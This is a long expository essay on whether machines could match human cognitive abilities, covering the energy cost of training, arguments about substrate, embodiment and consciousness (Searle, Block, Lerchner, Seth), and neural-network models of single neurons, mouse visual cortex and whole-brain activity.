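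Training a model, by contrast, can use far more energy than a brain does. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI multiplied 246 million hours of chip time by the power each chip draws, then allowed for cooling and other equipment. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI. If we assume that a brain draws 17 watts throughout, it uses about 3 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. The energy estimated for training Grok 4 could therefore run about 100,000 brains for that long.

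*The human brain is not a machine*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended such figures by pointing out that a person also needs about twenty years of food before becoming smart. A body running at about 100 watts uses 17.5 megawatt-hours in that time, so the energy used to train Grok 4 could still have fed nearly 18,000 people to adulthood. Developers also use several times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. However, a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

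These energy requirements are not fixed. Google reports in *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* that the energy used for its median text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in twelve months. The power needed to train the largest models has meanwhile roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky, because developers put the savings into bigger models.

### Practical medium dependence

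Current models may be practical only because they leave out most of what brains do. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), argues that adding the rest would take a prohibitive amount of resources. She calls a system practically medium-independent if people could feasibly implement a formal description of it in a fundamentally different material, and if that description is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do. "Feasibly" means with resources that humans could reasonably expect to have. Microsoft Word would qualify because engineers could run it on hardware made of other chemicals, though not on the brass gears of a Victorian calculating engine.

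In her view, no description of the brain is both rich enough and practical to run. Artificial neural networks are practical to run but omit the brain's chemistry, including processes that govern how connections change with learning. A simulation of every relevant molecule might be rich enough, but scaling one up even to the circuit behind a single mental task would take too much computation.

Chirimuuta supports this with an argument from evolution, starting with the example of an arm used for signalling. If only up and down count as signals, each signal carries one bit, the information in a single yes or no. If an observer can tell eight angles apart, the same arm carries three bits per signal. The richer code depends on how a particular shoulder moves, so it is harder to transfer to a lamp or a flag. Building and maintaining neurons takes a lot of resources, so evolution favoured brains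 that got as much signalling as possible out of their material. A brain whose functions could easily move to silicon would have to leave most of the physical properties of its cells unused, and Chirimuuta argues that evolution would have selected against such waste.

There is good evidence that brains economise on energy. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), neurons could transmit the most information at about 250 pulses per second, but on average they fire about four times per second. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey explains that evolution maximised information per unit of energy, which is highest below ten pulses per second. Similarly, LMU Munich's account of work by Philipp Haueis and David Colaço notes that thick nerve fibres carry signals faster than thin ones but transmit less information per unit of energy. Brains also reuse chemistry that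 cells already had for other purposes, so processing information is not clearly separate from staying alive.

A machine might not need the same chemistry as the brain. A sailing boat crosses a lake by exploiting the wind and the shape of its hull. A motorboat copies almost none of this and still gets across, though it has to burn fuel. Chirimuuta shows that an exact copy of the brain's methods would take a lot of resources in silicon, but a different method might produce the same behaviour with fewer. She allows for this, because her conclusion that human-like artificial general intelligence on digital hardware is infeasible concerns machines that approximate the brain's own processes and have the whole set of human capacities, including consciousness. She doesn't deny that networks may have an "alien form of information processing" that we might want to call intelligence.

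Chirimuuta says that researchers still need to estimate how much computation it would take to copy the brain's chemistry, and whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something closer to a cosmic limit. Neuroscientists also disagree about how much detail matters. She cites work from 2018 in which a highly simplified model of part of a mouse's visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Philosophers who defend medium independence, such as Zoe Drayson, reply that computations are formal and therefore never tied to one material. Chirimuuta, whose argument is deliberately about the resources required, answers that this does not show another material is feasible if it would have to fill a data centre the size of Asia.

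Chirimuuta's argument leads to a prediction about neuromorphic chips, most of which copy the brain's electrical pulses and ignore its chemical signals. If she is right, such chips will save energy but won't match the brain's combination of efficiency, robustness and adaptability. To get closer, engineers will have to use materials more and more like living tissue, until their field merges with synthetic biology. If she is wrong, making chips more like the brain will eventually stop improving them, and engineers can stay with silicon.

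The early results don't distinguish between these. Some engineers have made artificial synapses from organic but non-living materials. These can run on low power but tend to be slow, variable and unstable. Others have used living cells. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its academic partners reported that about 800,000 neurons in a dish had learned to keep up slightly longer rallies in Pong, which is very far from a general-purpose machine. A clearer test would be whether chips that add chemical signalling to pulses learn noticeably better for the same energy.

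### Continuous quantities and noise

A related objection is that brains are analogue. The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, and so does the concentration of a chemical such as dopamine as it spreads through tissue. A digital computer stores each quantity with a limited number of digits. If thought depended on the exact values of these quantities, no digital machine could reproduce it, even in principle. Substrate independence would then fail for digital machines, although an analogue device made of something other than neurons might still work.

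The usual reply is that noise makes most of the digits useless. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how much information one reading of a noisy signal can carry. If the signal's power is S and the power of random, bell-curved noise is N, the limit in bits is

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

If a signal is a thousand times as powerful as the noise, C is about 5 bits, enough to distinguish 32 levels. If it is a million times as powerful, C is only about 10 bits. A cell can improve on a single reading by averaging many, but averaging 10,000 independent inputs makes the noise 100 times smaller, which adds fewer than seven bits. Computers routinely use 32-bit numbers, which can take about four billion values.

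Brains are noisy. Quanta Magazine reports that when a pulse arrives at a synapse, the junction with the next cell, the synapse releases its chemical signal only about 20% of the time. This randomness may be useful. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* describes a model network in which random release saves energy. But a program can imitate random release by using random numbers. Over long distances, brains rely on all-or-nothing pulses, which *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* calls "effectively digital signals". The timing of these pulses varies continuously, but it is also noisy, so a limited number of digits is enough to represent it.

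The remaining part of the objection is again about the resources that computing requires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar pointed out in 1998 that an analogue circuit can add two electric currents by joining two wires, whereas a typical digital circuit needs about 240 transistors to add two 8-bit numbers. Chirimuuta draws on his work to make the general point that analogue computing can use far less energy and space, while digital computing is better at keeping noise out.

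The amount of computation needed to simulate diffuse chemical signals depends heavily on the level of detail. To simulate a chemical spreading through a cubic millimetre of tissue, a program can divide the tissue into a billion cubes, each a thousandth of a millimetre wide. With the simplest method, it has to update each cube more than a thousand times per simulated second. Using cubes ten times as wide would reduce their number by a factor of 1,000 and the updates per cube by a factor of 100, so the simulation would need 100,000 times less computation. Whether the coarser version is good enough depends on how precisely neurons respond to the chemical, which has to be measured.

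### Bodies that do part of the work

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a machine would need a body as well as a brain. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked attempts to program intelligence as facts and rules. One of his examples was recognising a chair. Chairs come in countless shapes, but people can sit on all of them, which we understand because our bodies bend at the knee and get tired. A programmer could write these facts down, but the program would then need rules about which facts matter in which situation, and further rules about when to apply those rules. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies and needs make some things stand out as relevant.

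Later research found a more direct role for the body. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a two-legged machine that walked down a gentle slope without a motor or a computer, because its legs swung like pendulums. Steven Collins and colleagues added small motors in 2005, and their robot walked on level ground using about as much energy for its weight as a person does. They estimated that Honda's Asimo, which controlled its joints closely, needed at least ten times as much. Even a dead trout swam upstream when the swirls behind an obstacle bent its body in the right rhythm. A model of the trout's brain would leave out the body's contribution to swimming.

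Surroundings can also simplify a calculation. A fielder in baseball could work out where a high ball will land from its speed, angle and spin. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed an easier way. Suppose the ball travels 15 metres per second horizontally and lands after four seconds, 60 metres away. If we ignore the air and take gravity as 10 metres per second squared, the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder changes like this:

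| Time | Fielder at the landing spot | 10 m too close to the batter | 10 m too far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 seconds | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.60 |

For a fielder standing at the landing spot, the ratio rises at a steady rate. If the rise speeds up, the fielder should run back, and if it slows down, the fielder should run forward. Running until the rise is steady leads the fielder to the right place without calculating a trajectory. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed people catching balls in the 1990s and found that the catchers ran at speeds that kept the rise nearly steady.

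In cases like this, the brain's input-output function is only part of what produces the behaviour. An exact copy of a fielder's brain would misjudge its steps in a robot with longer legs, at least until it learned to use them. To model what a person can do, one therefore has to model or replace the body and its surroundings too.

This doesn't mean that the body has to be flesh. McGeer's walker was a machine, and programs can simulate bodies too. In 2021 Agrim Gupta and colleagues evolved simulated creatures with different limbs, each of which had to learn to move. Within about ten generations, evolution had produced bodies that learned in roughly half the time. Dreyfus himself wrote in 2007 that a computer model of the brain would need a detailed description of a body and motivations like ours before it could learn to act intelligently in our world. That is a demanding requirement, but a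 program could in principle meet it. The embodiment argument therefore also raises the price of a capable machine rather than ruling one out. (Some people who stress the body add that consciousness needs life, which is a claim about experience, not capability.)

Machines need a lot of practice and energy for physical skills. In 2019 OpenAI taught a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, which took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Many humanoid robots also have to recharge after a few hours, according to The Straits Times.

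Lacking a body has limited machines' use of language much less than Dreyfus expected. Language models have no bodies, but they can answer questions about chairs and tired legs. A defender of Dreyfus can correctly reply that people with bodies wrote the text the models learned from, but this means a machine can learn much of what bodies teach from text. It is less clear how much of that knowledge carries over to physical work. In 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics, a version of its Gemini model that controls robot arms using camera images and spoken instructions. It could use some of Gemini's general knowledge to handle unfamiliar objects, but it also needed thousands of hours of demonstrations on real robots.

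## Arguments about understanding and consciousness, and whether they limit what machines can do

Some philosophers hold that a program could respond exactly as a person does and still understand nothing. They reject the thinking claim, that running the right function is enough to make a computer think. What a machine can do depends instead on the approximation claim, so the question here is whether lacking understanding or experience would make a machine worse at any task.

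### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Schank's program had stored knowledge about restaurants, so it could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions this. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against this claim.

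Searle imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, and the rules identify the characters only by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions, and he follows the rules to pass characters back. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, he concludes that no computer understands Chinese just because it runs a program. For him, the Chinese characters lack intentionality, the property of being about something, which the word "hamburger" has because he understands it to be about hamburgers.

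The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that this system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook and did every step in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) disagrees in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, where he calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Mr. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Dr. Jekyll does, if certain other conditions for understanding hold. Searle thinks this begs the question, because the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are right. He adds that a stomach also processes information under some description, but nobody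 thinks it understands anything.

McCarthy is right that a process can have abilities that the person carrying it out lacks. Someone could work through a chess program by hand, with the board coded as numbers, and beat a strong player without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with chess. Searle can reply that understanding is not like playing chess, but we can judge how well the process plays, or how well it answers in Chinese, without deciding who or what understands.

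According to the robot reply, the program would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still learns no Chinese. He also notes that anyone who gives this reply concedes that symbol manipulation alone is not enough.

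Another reply, closer to neural networks, is that the program could simulate every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle answers by imagining that he follows instructions to operate the valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but he thinks it absurd to say that he and the pipes together understand Chinese. His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether a program uses rules or vectors, and he extends it to any simulation of the mind on a Turing machine.

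None of this gives a reason to expect wrong answers. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers, because he wants to show that perfect performance is not enough for understanding. He also accepts that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, until we learned that it was running a program. A person following the rules by hand would in practice be hopelessly slow, but a computer would not.

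Other arguments about understanding do predict failures. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people on separate islands. When one of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has learned only from words. Experiments can test this claim about performance, and it hasn't held up well as a forecast. Language models trained on text alone soon gave sensible answers to many questions of this kind. Advice about bears in their training texts may explain this ability, but it doesn't show that the models lack it.

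### A lookup table for conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a different machine to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. Its programmers store every sensible conversation of up to an hour. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins with everything said so far and gives the next line. It could pass any hour-long conversation test, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster. A person and this machine could have the same input-output function for that hour and still differ in intelligence.

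The machine is physically impossible, even for much shorter conversations. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers conversations of 100 words, which take less than a minute to speak, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The number of possible sequences is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table for sequences of just twenty words would already need one entry per atom. It doesn't help much to leave out the nonsense, as Block does. If only ten words made sense at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 words.

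Block knew that the numbers were enormous, but his point was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be imaginable. A real network with a trillion 16-bit weights stores about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few to hold a reply for every possible conversation. If it converses sensibly on topics that its users choose freely, it must be computing most of its answers, rather than looking them up, by some method that also works for conversations nobody has had before.

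Choi applies the same reasoning to Searle's rulebook. Someone outside the room can ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite book can't list all the answers and has to contain a method. Even for twenty-digit numbers alone, a table of the sums of all pairs needs nearly 10⁴⁰ entries, while the method that children learn needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying.

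Choi turns this into a measure, which he calls intelligence density:

I = log N / C

Here N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce (outputs that don't help predict each other), and C is the length of the system's full description in bits. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01, and larger tables have even lower densities. A system "knows" a subject, in Choi's sense, if N can grow without limit while C stays fixed. Oddly, an adding circuit does not know addition by this definition, because it needs more parts to add longer numbers, although it makes no mistakes with the numbers it was built for.

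Choi says that this refutes Searle's premise that rules for symbols can't be sufficient for meaning, at least in subjects with correct answers. This would probably not trouble Searle, because he allows the rulebook to contain any program, including one that generalises, and he could follow the carrying rule in Chinese numerals without knowing that they were numerals. Choi defines meaning as whatever arrangement of operations yields correct answers, which assumes what Searle denies. Choi's argument is much better against the lookup table, which is the case that matters for capability. A student who has memorised last year's exam answers does as well as one who understands the subject only if the questions stay the same.

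### Whether a rock runs every program

Searle wrote in 1980 that the information in the Chinese room exists only in the eyes of the programmers and interpreters. He later claimed that, under some description, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. Hilary Putnam, who had once compared minds to machine tables, gave a general version of this argument in 1988. If almost anything can count as running any program, then running a program can't be what makes something a mind.

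The turnstile from the earlier discussion of machine tables illustrates the argument. Suppose a visitor inserts a coin, pushes through, and inserts another coin while a rock nearby warms in the sun.

| Moment | Turnstile | Rock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | locked | 20.1 °C |
| After a coin | unlocked | 20.2 °C |
| After a push | locked | 20.3 °C |
| After a coin | unlocked | 20.4 °C |

If we define "locked" for the rock as being at 20.1 or 20.3 degrees, and "unlocked" as 20.2 or 20.4, the rock has gone through the same states as the turnstile. With enough freedom in the definitions, we could match the rock to a run of any program.

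David Chalmers replied that one matching run is not enough. If the visitor had pushed first instead of inserting a coin, a real turnstile would have stayed locked, but the rock would still have warmed to 20.2 degrees. A system runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right states for other inputs. In 1996 Chalmers found that cleverer definitions could satisfy even this condition for simple machine tables, so he added that when a program's state has many parts, each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these must affect each other as the program specifies. An ordinary rock is very unlikely to meet this requirement.

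A device's physical behavior can still leave open which function it computes. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that outputs 5 volts if both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The device computes "and" if 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts stands for 0, but it computes "or" if those meanings are swapped.

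The outcome of this dispute has no effect on what machines can do. If the device controls a vault that opens at 5 volts, the vault opens only when both keys are turned, whatever anyone calls the voltages. Nobody can use Searle's wall to write a letter. A user would have to work out what WordStar would do before finding the description under which the wall runs it, so the wall would contribute nothing to the computation.

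### The abstraction fallacy

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Lerchner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, uses the observer-relative view of computation to argue that no program can be conscious. In his account, physics explains why a transistor settles at a stable voltage, but someone has to decide that all the voltages in a certain range count as the same symbol, "1". He argues that only a conscious being, which he calls a mapmaker, can make that decision. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it may make no difference to the computation, because the mapmaker treats the two voltages as the same.

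Lerchner illustrates this with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on how we read them, the voltages could be a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of stock prices. He concludes that some physical processes give rise to consciousness, that conscious beings form concepts from their experience, and that only then can they assign symbols to the concepts and compute with them. On this account, a program can't produce the conscious being it depends on, because that being has to exist before anything counts as a program. He thinks functionalists have the order wrong when they say that physical processes give rise to computation and that computation gives rise to consciousness.

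Lerchner's claim that only a mapmaker can sort voltages is open to doubt. Piccinini and others define computation by which differences affect the mechanism itself. In a working chip, the next transistor responds in much the same way to 4.9 volts as to 5.0, even when nobody is observing it. Lerchner answers that stable states don't form an alphabet until someone specifies which states count. But his melody example shows only that the voltages don't determine what the symbols are about, not that they leave open which voltages the machine treats alike.

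Lerchner also argues that meaning has no effects in a computer, since a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold and not because of any pain. The same seems to be true of a neuron, which fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. He would say that in a living body the experience is part of the physical process. But he would then need to explain why the physical process in a chip, which changes with the program, could not also include experience, and his account of symbols doesn't explain this.

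A post on the forum LessWrong, *Computation Enables Action*, calls the claimed impossibility absurd, arguing that there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner's paper contains an answer to this objection. He doesn't limit consciousness to living things, and he allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical makeup, never because of its program.

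Lerchner expects "highly capable" artificial general intelligence to be possible and describes it as a sophisticated tool without feelings. If such intelligence is a matter of capability, his paper is consistent with the forecasts of it by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious* had reported an apparent conflict between the two. Lerchner also accepts that machines are getting better at reproducing the behaviour people associate with consciousness, so he wants any claim that a machine is conscious to rest on the machine's physics.

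### Life, consciousness and other planets

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness may depend on being alive. As Campero and colleagues describe his view, a living body has to keep regulating itself, and this need shapes it at every level, down to the chemistry of single cells. A brain therefore has no clean division between software and hardware, and there may be no program to copy onto a chip. Seth treats this as a plausible hypothesis that he has not proved. He also warns against assuming that consciousness comes with intelligence, since in his view a machine could become far more intelligent without experiencing anything.

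The philosophers Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel reply to Seth and others with an argument about extraterrestrials. Schwitzgebel writes in *New Paper in Draft* that creatures with sophisticated behaviour have probably evolved many times in the observable universe, and that some of them are probably made of materials quite different from ours. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that the Earth has a special place, and it would similarly be strange if only the creatures made like us were conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume at least a thousand technological civilisations, about one per billion galaxies, which is far below the median estimate in a survey of scientists.

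Readers of the announcement objected that nobody has observed any such civilisation, and that the argument assumes the variety of materials it needs. The two philosophers also disagree about whether their conclusion extends to computer chips. Their argument about consciousness starts from the assumption that very different materials can support sophisticated behaviour, which is the part relevant to what machines can do. Seth can accept this while rejecting the conclusion, but the argument provides no independent evidence for the assumption.

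Seth's view could still matter for performance if consciousness does useful work, for example by helping an animal to handle unfamiliar situations. A machine without consciousness would then be worse at this unless it had some other way to do the same work. At least one major theory of consciousness implies that there always is another way. Integrated information theory measures consciousness by how strongly a system's parts depend on each other as causes and effects. It assigns none at all to a network in which signals only travel forwards. Campero and colleagues point out that such a network can nevertheless implement any input-output function, so it could do whatever a conscious system with loops does. (It might have to be far larger.)

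### Which objections concern performance

Campero and colleagues classify fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines by level and by degree of strength. Level 1 objections are that machines can't produce the right outputs for the right inputs. Level 2 objections are that machines don't arrive at their outputs in the right way, even if the outputs are right. Level 3 objections concern the machine's physical make-up. Degree 1 objections are that computation isn't what makes a system conscious, which doesn't rule out conscious digital machines. Degree 2 objections are that there are serious practical obstacles to digital consciousness, and degree 3 objections are that it is impossible.

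Their subject is consciousness, so the last column of this table goes beyond their classification.

| Objection | Level | Degree | Could a digital machine still perform as well as a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | 1 | 3 | No, at least in mathematics |
| Chaotic systems (Landgrebe and Smith) | 1 | 3 | No |
| Too much computation | 1 | 2 | In principle, but not in practice |
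| Analogue processing is necessary | 2 | 3 | Yes, if approximate values are enough |
| Computation depends on what might have happened | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Integrated information theory | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Biological complexity (Seth) | 3 | 2 | Yes, unless the biology is also needed for performance |

An objection can thus be a strong argument against machine consciousness without limiting what machines can do. Some proponents of integrated information theory take it to rule out consciousness in digital computers, but the theory allows those computers to behave exactly as conscious beings do. The objection that thought takes too much computation is a weaker argument against machine consciousness, but if it is correct, machines cannot match human abilities.

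Campero and colleagues don't classify the Chinese room argument, because they think it is unclear whether Searle is targeting programs that follow explicit rules or every kind of computation. His answer about the water pipes suggests he means every kind. On either reading, the argument can't belong at level 1, since the room gives all the right answers. Lerchner's paper appeared after their classification. His argument belongs at level 3, but its degree is harder to settle, because he writes that digital architectures can't have experiences, which would make it degree 3, while his reasoning about symbols supports only the degree 1 claim that a program is never what makes a machine conscious.

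Searle, Block and Lerchner therefore give no reason to expect machines to be less capable than people. Neither does Seth, unless living tissue turns out to be necessary for performance as well. But they don't show that machines will match people either. Searle assumes that someone has written a perfect rulebook for Chinese. Whether anyone could write one, or train a network that does the same job, depends on how complicated the human input-output function is.

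## How complicated a function brain tissue computes

Neuroscientists have fitted networks to single cells, to patches of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) and to recordings of whole brains, but nobody has measured a whole person's input-output function. The fitted functions range in complexity from a seven-layer network for one cell to a single matrix for an entire brain at rest.

### One neuron

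A unit in an artificial network adds up its inputs and applies one nonlinearity. A large neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs along its branching dendrites, where they can affect each other before they reach the cell body. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained networks of various sizes to imitate a pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron in the cortex. They looked for a network that could do this accurately, to find out how much complexity the dendrites add to the neuron's computation.

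Beniaguev and colleagues took their training data from an existing computer model of a cell in a rat's cortex. The model calculates the voltage in each small piece of the dendrites from a dozen kinds of ion channel, the pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. The researchers sent the simulated cell random pulses equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses, each active about once a second, and 2,000 inhibitory synapses, each active four times a second. The cell fired about once a second. For every millisecond, a network received the recent pulses and had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired.

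As a check, they first imitated a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total decay over time, and fires when it crosses a threshold. A network with one hidden unit was enough to match it. They got a good fit to the detailed cell only with seven layers. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers and reports that the network also did well on inputs very different from those it was trained on.

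AUC measures how well the network predicted pulses. It is the probability that the network gave a higher chance of firing to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.991, and it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

The AUC is less impressive than it looks, because the cell was silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. At the threshold Beniaguev and colleagues chose, the network wrongly predicted a pulse in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two false alarms per second, compared with one real pulse. Some of these were probably real pulses predicted at slightly the wrong time, since a prediction one millisecond late counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

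Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors. These pass much more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so the effect of a pulse depends on whether neighbouring synapses have been active in the past few tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated it just as well, though the cell was still more complicated than a single artificial unit.

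The main limit of this work is that the network copied a computer model rather than a living cell, so it misses anything real neurons do that the model leaves out. The simulated synapses also kept fixed strengths, so the result doesn't cover learning. Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that a direct test on a real neuron is not yet possible, because researchers can neither record from all of its synapses at once nor stimulate them all.

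Beniaguev and colleagues warned that the size of their network was an upper bound, since a smaller one might do the same job. They released their data so that others could look for one. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues found several in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). Their ELM neuron has about twenty memory units, whose contents fade at different rates, and a small network that updates them at every step. A second version first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite, so the small network has far fewer numbers to process.

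| Network that imitates the simulated cell | Adjustable numbers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit that sums, forgets and fires | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million | about 0.991 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | about 0.991 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 |
| ELM neuron with summed branches | 8,104 | about 0.991 |
| Smaller version of the same | 5,329 | 0.9915 |

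The ten million numbers therefore reflected the kind of network more than the cell. The deep network has no memory, so it has to work out the cell's state from the recent inputs at every millisecond, while a recurrent network carries that state forward. The savings are conditional, though, because the version with summed branches needs information about which inputs are neighbours on the dendrite, and it did worse when Spieler and colleagues broke up that order.

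The simple unit in the first row is still a poor copy, ranking the two milliseconds wrongly about 9% of the time, ten times as often as the others. On this evidence, a pyramidal cell computes something clearly more complicated than a weighted sum with a threshold, but a few thousand numbers are enough to describe that computation.

One could also replace a complicated neuron with several simple units. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, tested whether many simple neurons or fewer complicated ones make better use of a fixed number of parameters. They built recurrent networks out of ELM neurons and trained them on two tasks, adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. For a given number of parameters, networks with very many simple neurons and networks with a few very complicated ones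 both did badly. When they quadrupled the number of parameters on the Wikipedia task, the best network grew from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

This suggests a reason for brains to have complicated neurons, though the experiment used artificial networks and brains have different constraints. It isn't evidence that simple units are inadequate, because adding more neurons of the same kind kept improving the results.

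### A patch of visual cortex

Researchers can study a whole area of cortex using real recordings. Wang, Fahey and colleagues showed videos to 14 mice and recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex, using a protein that glows when a neuron is active (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025). The mice were awake and could run on a treadmill, but their heads were held still.

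The network has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eyes to work out what it could see of the screen, and another tracks its running and pupil size, which reflect how alert it is. A large core turns these inputs into visual features. A readout then predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of 512 features at one place in the image. The core is the same for all mice, so the part of the function specific to each neuron is a linear map with 512 weights and a position.

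Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other parts to new mice, using only natural videos. They scored the predictions by dividing the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by the correlation a perfect model could reach, which is below 1 because neurons respond a little differently each time they receive the same input. A perfect model would therefore score 1. With less than 30 minutes of video from each new mouse, the median neuron scored above 0.65. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of video to reach that score.

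The harder test used types of images that were not in the network's training data: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and clouds of moving dots. The shared core improved predictions for all of them. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of natural video was enough for a median score above 0.55. The network also reproduced some classic measurements of single cells. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and for the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference, the predicted and measured angles were typically within 4 degrees of each other.

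That is good evidence that the function is not an arbitrary table. Unlike the baker's curve, the network still worked on inputs very different from those it was fitted to. Its weights also contained information about anatomy, although its training data did not. Wang and colleagues could tell which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to from its 512 weights 68% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

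But the network failed to capture more than half of the predictable variation in a typical neuron. Squaring the score gives roughly the share captured, and 0.65 squared is about 0.42. Accuracy was still rising with more data, so part of the gap may close. The imaging took only six or seven snapshots a second, too few to show the timing of single pulses. Wang and colleagues also note that they modelled only parts of the mouse's visual system, using recordings made while the animal watched passively.

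A much smaller network may be enough for the first stage of visual processing. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes two-layer networks that predict how neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice and monkeys respond to photographs. How complicated a piece of brain seems depends on how varied its inputs are and how precisely we want to predict its output. The seven-layer network for a single cell had to predict every pulse to the millisecond from thousands of random inputs, while the two-layer networks only had to predict how strongly a neuron responds to a picture.

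### The whole brain

At the largest scale, the nonlinearity seems to disappear altogether. Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2020), in *Is the brain macroscopically linear?*, compared linear and nonlinear models of brain activity in people who were resting. They used scans of 700 people, made with functional MRI, which tracks the oxygen in the brain's blood, and recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of another 122. In its simplest form, the linear model is

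x(t) = Wx(t − 1) + e(t)

Here x(t) lists the activity in each of the scan's 116 regions at one moment, x(t − 1) is the same list one scan earlier, and e(t) is the model's prediction error. The matrix W has 116 × 116 = 13,456 weights.

Nozari and colleagues compared the models on how well they predicted the next measurement in data held back from training, whether their errors still contained a pattern that a better model could have used, and how long they took to compute. Linear models did best on all three. One nonlinear family predicted the scans about as well, but only with settings that made it practically linear. The team also predicted one region's activity from another's, a case where they could estimate the best predictor of any kind, and a straight line did just as well.

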